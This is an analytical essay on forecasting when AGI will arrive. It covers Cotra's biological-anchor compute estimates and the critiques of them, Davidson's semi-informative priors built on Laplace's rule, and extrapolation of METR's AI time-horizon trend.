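Computing power is the condition that forecasters have studied most. They can count it in arithmetic operations, and Sarma and colleagues include its trends among the few inputs to AGI forecasts with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. It is much harder to say how much computation AGI needs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its estimates on the human brain, the only general intelligence available to study. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition concerns AI's economic effects, but her estimates are for a system with roughly human abilities.

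Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Estimates based on biology vary with what one counts as the brain's "training". The medians below come from a summary by the research group Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median operations | Weight |
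|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with training examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
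| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that AGI needs more than any of these.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied her central estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second, by the billion seconds in 32 years. The result is 10²⁴ operations, only about ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. She thought this was far too low, because if it were right, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative system already. AI systems also need much more practice than people do, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and falling objects. She therefore raised the estimate about a thousandfold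 and removed most of the values companies could already afford, which left a median near 10²⁸.

To estimate how much computation evolution took, Ajeya Cotra assumed that animals with neurons had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ were alive at any moment, and that the average one performed about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a nematode worm. Multiplying these gives about 10⁴¹ operations.

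Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. For these, the total number of training operations is the operations per second of experience, times the seconds of experience in each training example, times the number of examples. Cotra put the operations per second at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, and the number of examples at roughly twenty trillion. If each example lasts nine hours, the total is about 6 × 10³³, within a factor of five or so of the medium-horizon median. The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. That might take a few words for a system learning to write grammatical English, but years for one learning to run a company. Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

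The genome anchor assumes long training examples and very few adjustable values, about 750 million. Cotra doubted it because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost of training, a couple of million dollars should have been enough to train a mouse-sized system that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, and nobody had done that.

The medians in the table span thirteen orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, counted seventeen orders of magnitude in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), starting from the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴. He imagined a pessimist replying that such a range "barely constrains our expectations at all".

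### From operations to years

That complaint is less damaging than it looks, because computing power has grown exponentially. Forecasters usually work with effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If an algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles. Then

years remaining = (log₁₀ requirement − log₁₀ present effective compute) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

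Suppose that present effective compute is 10²⁶ and that AGI needs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³⁶. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, it will reach the requirement in two to ten years, so a hundred-million-fold uncertainty about the requirement becomes eight years of uncertainty about the date. At half an order of magnitude a year, it will take four to twenty years, and the uncertainty is sixteen years. If growth stops before it reaches the requirement, because chips stop improving or money runs out, AGI never arrives by this route.

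Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. Combined with the six anchors, these trends gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

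Some of her choices had a limited effect on the dates. When Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and altered the speed of progress in both chips and algorithms, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of his changes pushed the date earlier and others later, so this was a mild test.

All of these dates apply to only one condition, having enough computation for AGI. Cotra's dates are dates for transformative AI only if researchers can find a workable design by the time they can afford to train it.

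### Whether brains are a guide to machines

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued against forecasting AGI from estimates of the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had tried a similar method in 1988. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years earlier than he predicted, but strong AI did not follow.

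Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at any given level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed, using methods unlike any engineer's. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast seems silly because people know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AGIs use computation, and in his view that ignorance is the only reason a forecast based on the brain's computing power seems sensible.

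He also thought Cotra's dates were probably too late. Neurons typically fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with fewer operations. Researchers also keep learning, so by 2040 they would have found a way to build AGI with less computation than Cotra had estimated.

Her model already allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky replied that new methods do more than reduce the computing power that old ones need. If algorithms had only become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, the methods of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 when given fifty times the computing power, which he found absurd. Computer chess results that the researcher Paul Christiano brought to the discussion support both sides. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth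 of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, the saving would have been well over a thousandfold, which makes hardware look more important. But no realistic amount of hardware would raise the 1995 algorithms to the standard of 2015.

Cotra had anticipated part of the criticism. She thought her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Epoch AI therefore describes her question as a "soft upper bound". AGI will arrive by whichever route succeeds first, so a date for one workable route, even a wasteful one, is a date by which AGI should have arrived. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, took this view in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes.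 He agreed with most of the critics' points but still thought the method useful, and he believed Cotra mostly agreed with him.

Karnofsky also replied to the point about the 20 watts. He would have taken a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more electrical power, and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He thought that computation, unlike electrical power, had this kind of record. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, argued that new methods tend to appear once there is enough computing power to experiment with them, which would make hardware a reasonable guide to progress in methods too. Together, these replies are stronger than either alone, but both rely on AI's past progress, and neither shows how much computation AGI needs.

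### The forecast six years on

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. She did so because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training on short examples, and seen faster progress than she expected.

By 2026 there were enough data to identify the largest error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, Alexander reported that Cotra and Davidson, who had extended her model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it had grown 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude). Alexander puts the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The formula above gives about 21 years at the slower rate and fewer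 than 12 at the faster one, which moves the date from 2041 or 2042 to about 2032. The full models are more complicated, and Cotra's assumed that growth would slow over time. When John Crox, a forecasting analyst, put the measured growth into Davidson's version in 2025, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but she underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which efficiency doubled every 16 months, then lengthened the doubling time because a transformative system seemed harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear score. Later research found much faster gains on difficult, unfinished problems than on easy ones. She had also written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, which the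 blogger Nostalgebraist noticed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had warned that treating uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers made her forecast too confident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance that a transformative system would arrive by the median date people were quoting in 2026.

Alexander judged that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI well before 2050 but wrong, so far, about the reason, because no new paradigm had replaced the scaling of neural networks. The largest change came around 2024, when developers invented models that use more computation to reason before they answer, but he considered this too small to count as a new paradigm.

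Alexander's verdict on the anchors is less secure. Past growth in effective compute can be measured, but the only way to test the requirement of about 10³⁵ is to reach it. His evidence for it is that AI has improved about as much as the anchors would suggest, and that the corrected date of 2030 agrees with current opinion. But current opinion could be wrong, and models like Cotra's have influenced some forecasters. He also argues that the short-horizon anchor must be too low, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But that anchor is based on the length of training examples, which can differ from the length of the tasks a trained system can do. Cotra thought skills learned from short examples might carry over to long projects, and if they do, her short-horizon anchor could still be right.

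### Ideas that may be missing

Other researchers think that no amount of computing power will be enough for AGI without a new idea. They usually have in mind an idea that would let a system learn on the job, learn from few examples, or understand the physical world.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for learning on the job in a June 2025 essay. A person learns the saxophone by playing, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Language models learn their work in much the same way, because an ordinary model's internal settings do not change after training and it can only consult notes. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a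 dead end for this reason. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and his candidates included learning continuously and learning from a few examples.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in a conversation with Patel in February 2026. He thought very broad training, combined with the ability to read very long inputs, might be enough. A new employee has to learn many things on the job that a model has already read about, and a model that can take in every document and message from the past month may not need to remember them more deeply. GPT-6 Astra's poor results on practical office work fit Patel's account, but they could equally come from carelessness or bad planning, because such tests don't isolate learning. A better test would give a system and a person the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare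 how much each improves.

AGI may need to learn from far fewer examples than current AI does. Cotra calculated that GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes, and that AlphaStar played *StarCraft* for the equivalent of ten thousand lifetimes. Joscha Bach still considered this need for data a weakness of the systems of 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people, and François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

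Results on Chollet's own test have since challenged their argument. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids and asks for the rule that turns one into another. When a harder version appeared in March 2025, leading models scored below 10%, but by February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 had reached about 85%. This roughly fits Cotra's 2020 suggestion that quick learning might emerge once models were large enough. The result shows that a system trained on a large part of the internet can learn a new rule from three examples, but not that it could do so with less training data.

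People may not learn from so little data either. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* estimated that a person takes in 10¹⁵ bits of sensory data over about thirty years. GPT-3's training text, at no more than 20 bits per word fragment, comes to about 6 × 10¹² bits, less than a hundredth as much. When another reader raised this comparison, the first commenter replied that much of what people see is repetitive, and cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and still learned to write books. So people may need little data or a great deal, depending on whether repetitive sensory input counts.

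Yann LeCun uses similar arithmetic to argue a different point, that a system trained on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence. He says a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. If he is right about the child, Bach's complaint is much weaker, because the child has learned from an enormous amount of data too. LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds models of three-dimensional space, argued in November 2025 that spatial intelligence was the next frontier for AI.

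The lag in robotics is good evidence that AI understands the physical world poorly. Whether AGI needs a better understanding depends partly on the definition. Metaculus requires a system that can assemble a model car, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require robots. A system could meet Davidson's definition without hands, but it would still have to do cognitive work about physical things, such as designing a bracket or planning a building site. AI has helped prove mathematical theorems without physical experience, so a good deal of difficult thinking evidently doesn't depend on it.

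To show that any of these ideas is necessary, someone would have to show that every route to AGI passes through it. Critics have mostly shown that current systems do not learn the way people do. That is a reason to expect some weaknesses, and perhaps a later date, but engineers have often reached the same result by other means, as with aircraft that don't flap their wings. Believers in scaling can point to a long run of improvement, which shows that the method has not yet reached its limit, but not whether a limit exists or how near it is.

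### What the brain proves

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Brains similarly show that general intelligence is possible in a physical object, one that runs on about 20 watts. Some program could match them unless, as the physicist Roger Penrose has argued, they do something that no computer can do. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that AGI will come eventually, though he thinks brains are useless for estimating the date.

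The brain also suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to train an AGI. If Cotra's figures are right, some design can reach adult human ability with about 10²⁴ operations of learning. But nobody knows how to write that design down, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that shaped a newborn's genome.

Rerunning that evolutionary history in a computer seems like a guaranteed route to AGI, though it would take an enormous amount of computation. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. But her figure covers only the animals' nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the simulation would also need soil, weather, predators and prey, which could take far more computation than storing text or running a video game, so 10⁴¹ may not be an upper limit.

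Intelligence might also have evolved by luck. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did. People would see the same evidence whether evolution produced intelligence on every suitable planet or on only one in a billion, so its single known success doesn't show that a second run of the same length would succeed.

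## What decades without success imply

Researchers began trying to build AGI in 1956 and, on most definitions, had not succeeded by the end of 2026. A forecaster who knew nothing else about AI could turn that record into a probability with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He devised it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

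Laplace supposed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the sun has risen on each of the first n days, the probability that it rises on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). You get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes. Someone who has seen three sunrises should give the fourth an 80% chance instead of treating it as certain.

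In 2021 Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, treating each calendar year as a trial. From 1957 to 2020 there were 64 failures and no successes. With the two imaginary results added, that makes one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The probability of failing in all sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

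65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Davidson used this only as a starting point, because the rule has absurd consequences for the early years. Anyone who applied it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, which should make no difference. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

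By 2020 the length of a trial hardly affected the forecast, since monthly trials also give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the excessive optimism of Laplace's rule still raised it, because under the rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived before. A forecaster who had also allowed for the difficulty of the task in 1956 would have reached a lower figure in 2020.

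### Four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial would have produced AGI, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes, which are imaginary like Laplace's, controls how quickly failures lower the forecast. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many there have been.

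Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/N, there is one virtual success, and n trials have failed. Then

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n).

The chance that the next m trials all fail is (N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1). Nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1), so

chance of success within m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1).

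Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/81, the same 20% as before. With N at 300, Davidson's preferred value, it gives 16/379, or 4%. His count reached 70 failures at the end of 2026, with ten years left until the end of 2036, so the chance was 10/379, or 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first ten years | By 2036, as of the end of 2020 | By 2036, as of the end of 2026 | Median wait from the end of 2026 |
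|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 17% | 12% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The median wait, the value of m at which the chance of success is 50%, is N + n − 1. With N at 300, the median wait was 299 years in 1956, 363 at the end of 2020 and 369 at the end of 2026. Each failed year adds a year to the median wait because it is a little more evidence that the task is hard. The median date therefore moves two years later for every year that passes, from 2383 at the end of 2020 to 2395 at the end of 2026.

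Under Laplace's rule, the median further wait is almost exactly the time already spent. This resembles the common rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Davidson distrusts this rule of thumb because it predicts that a building put up a month ago will stand for another month, although we know that buildings usually last much longer.

The number of virtual successes matters less than the first-trial probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n/v), so each failure lowers the chance more when v is smaller. For example, fifty failures lower a first-trial probability of 1/100 to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was far too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He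 thought a v of 10 made the forecast respond too little to failures. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ends of that range give a 3.6% and a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The start date matters less when years are weighted by how much technological progress they saw. Attempts could be counted from about 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, this adds almost seven thousand failures and cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age saw much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by an estimate of its technological progress, everything before 1956 came to only 139 modern years, and the chance by 2036 was 3.1%. Starting instead in 2000, when enough computing power to match a brain first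 became affordable, raises it to 4.8%.

### Where one in three hundred comes from

The first-trial probability affects the answer most, and no one can measure it directly. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, knowing that others might choose different ones.

He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he conservatively gave such a field a 25% chance of succeeding within a century. Setting 100/(N + 99) equal to 25% gives an N of about 300. A more optimistic reading, a 50% chance within fifty years, gives an N of about 50.

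Another class served as a check on the method. He counted about ten technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 and that could transform society. If each had a high chance of success, one should arrive every few years, but he expected fewer than one every twenty years. This suggested a first-trial probability below 1/100.

Davidson also looked at how often new technology has transformed work and society. He assumed this had happened twice in history and again adjusted for faster recent progress. AGI cannot be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technology of any kind, so this gave an upper limit of about 1 in 130 on its annual chance of arriving. He also used a study of well-known mathematical conjectures, in which an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. These were his best data, but he considered them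 the least relevant because proving a conjecture is not much like building an AGI.

He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He preferred a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made that chance about 15%.

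Davidson argued that a method can give AGI a respectable chance without doing the same for the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would be very different. Alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone works on the stone now, and a forecaster should think it much more likely than AGI to be impossible. AGI has a serious field behind it, and the human brain is an existing example of general intelligence.

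### Counting work instead of years

Many more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so a calendar year is a crude measure of effort. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI. He used percentages because he was unsure how much work AGI would take, even to within a factor of ten.

He chose the new first-trial probability so that the forecast would stay the same if AI research grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. But AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that rate, the field does about two and a half years' worth of typical work each year, so the 64 years of failure count as about 160 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. Faster growth adds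 past failures as well as future chances, but when N is 300 the added chances affect the forecast more.

When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial, his central estimate rose to 15%. He expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and spending on the largest run to rise from under $5 million for GPT-3 to between $100 million and $100 billion.

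The other reason for the high figure is that half the weight went to versions with a late start. In these, AGI was impossible until developers could use about 10²¹ operations on one system. A human brain performs roughly that many in two weeks, and the assumption is that developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to find its faults. Training GPT-3 took only about 300 times as many operations, so these versions included few failures by 2020.

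The computation figures are the most out of date. His central case assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036 and no more after that, but companies had reached roughly that level by 2025, as Cotra expected. Developers have therefore probably already run most of the trials he expected before 2036. If spending keeps growing, they will run many more by then than he allowed for.

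### The combined forecast

Davidson gave a starting weight to each of these ways of counting and to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then adjusted the weights to account for the failures up to 2020. If one way of counting had implied a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another had implied 25%, the first's weight would double relative to the second's.

He set the starting weights by intuition. The economist Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, began by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that scatter them throughout and force readers to dig. The main assumptions, together with the results, are these:

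| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | None | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers' work | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | None | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

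The central forecast reaches 10% only around 2044, according to Epoch AI, and its median comes after 2100.

If a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, too much optimism in 1956 makes the forecast in 2020 more pessimistic. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a first-trial probability of 1/10. With these assumptions, 64 years of failure would be unlikely if AGI were possible, so by 2020 the chance that it is impossible has risen to 67%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, compared with 6.3% for a more cautious first-trial probability of 1/100.

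### Was 1957 a trial?

Davidson uses trials only as a convenient way of dividing up time or effort, so it doesn't matter that nobody built and tested a candidate AGI in 1957. A forecaster can begin with a judgment such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first twenty years. That implies a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials or 1/2161 with monthly trials, but both give about a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. The forecaster can also drop the trials and estimate directly how long AGI takes to build. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then corresponds to a median of 299 years from 1956. Neither approach requires identifying real trials, but the forecaster still has to decide how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, and nobody had much basis for judging that.

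The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is harder to defend. An inventor in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many years he spent on it. By the late 1870s, Thomas Edison's team could test one filament material after another, and each test had some chance of working. Even a problem that stays the same can become easier to solve. The Riemann hypothesis was surely more likely to be proved in 2026, when AI systems could help, than in 1926.

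Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that it made little difference to the answer. He tested this with the version of his model in which AGI requires achieving several goals, keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25% to make the comparison fair. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and to 6.9% with a hundred. When researchers had to achieve the goals one after another, the yearly chance came within a factor of two of the simple model's after about fifty years. He thought other reasonable models would also agree to within a factor of two, though he admitted his argument for this was not conclusive.

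Neither version assumes anything about how many goals were left in 2020. Suppose the forecaster knows that three independent goals are still unmet after 64 years of work on each. Laplace's rule gives each goal a 20% chance of being met by 2036, so the chance that all three will be met by then is 0.8%. By 2120 it is 22%. One reliable fact about what is missing can therefore matter more than everything in the original calculation. However, researchers disagree about what is missing.

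### What the prior is good for in 2026

Davidson deliberately left visible progress out of his forecast. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much research and computation had gone into AI and that AGI still did not exist. Given the same inputs, this person would make the same forecast at the end of 2026 whether the best AI could barely play checkers or had just helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

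He listed this as a weakness and expected readers to adjust his figures. In 2021 he thought the wide gap between AI and people should lower the forecast for the next few years, but expert surveys and Cotra's estimates should raise it for the coming decades. He also recalculated his central forecast for readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, and the chance by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. AGI in his sense had not arrived by the end of 2025, so 4.6% is a better starting point than the more widely quoted 8%.

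The calculation is still a good answer to the claim that seventy years of failure show AGI is a long way off. If the first-trial probability was 1/300, seventy failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. For the record alone to put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1%, a forecaster would need to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. The failures lower the estimate more for someone who thought AGI would be easy, for example from a first-trial probability of 1/50 to 1/120.

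But a forecaster in 2026 knows much more than the person in isolation. A 2.6% chance by 2036 means odds of about 37 to 1 against. To raise that chance to 50%, the forecaster would need evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. AI's recent progress is strong evidence, but probably not that strong, because much the same progress would be likely if AGI were coming in 2045.

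Recent progress is much better evidence against very late dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives a 79% chance that AGI is still more than a century away, which is hard to believe of a technology that already writes software and helps prove famous theorems. Suppose a forecaster decides that this progress rules out any date after 2060, but learns nothing else from it. The formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 and an 8.4% chance by 2060, so ruling out later dates raises the chance by 2036 to 31% (2.6 divided by 8.4). Davidson advised against using his method when there is a firm end date, and suggested alternatives such as spreading the probability evenly. An even spread over the 34 years to 2060 gives 29% by 2036. Either way, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of 2060, which can't be based on the record of failure since 1956.

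## Extending a measured trend to an unmeasured threshold

Forecasters can extend other trends in the same way as effective compute, including measures of what AI can already do. They need the present value, the doubling time, and the value when the milestone arrives. If growth is exponential,

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(value at the milestone ÷ present value).

Suppose weed covers 10 square meters of a pond and doubles every week. If the pond's area is 640 square meters, the weed will cover it in six weeks. Forecasters of AGI can measure a trend in AI capabilities, but they can't measure the level it must reach for AGI to arrive, which corresponds to the pond's area.

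### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind is in AI time horizons, measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

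METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI then tried each task about eight times. For each AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so the AI succeeds half the time when t equals h. The curve is symmetrical in ratios, so if an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of tasks a fifth as long (24 minutes), it should succeed at 20% of tasks five times as long (ten hours). The 80% horizons were in fact four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

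A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time at a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

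OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth has since sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

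METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for the newest models. In January 2026, it expanded its test to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, explains that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate drops to half. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

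Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts used for the whole original test. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks, including some that need judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

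### How long a horizon is enough?

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to date the Automated Coder (AC), so its forecasters had to guess what horizon an AC would have. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, this change removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings and brings the AC forward by a little over six months. His median date for the AC moved earlier by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the rest to faster progress, including a cut in his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

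The table shows how much the threshold matters. It assumes that GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings from eight hours | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 working hours) | 4.4 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| One year | 8.0 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
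| Three years | 9.6 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2032 |
| Forty years | 13.3 | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2034 |

A forty-year task is 480 times as long as a one-month task, but using it as the threshold makes the forecast date less than three years later at the faster rate.

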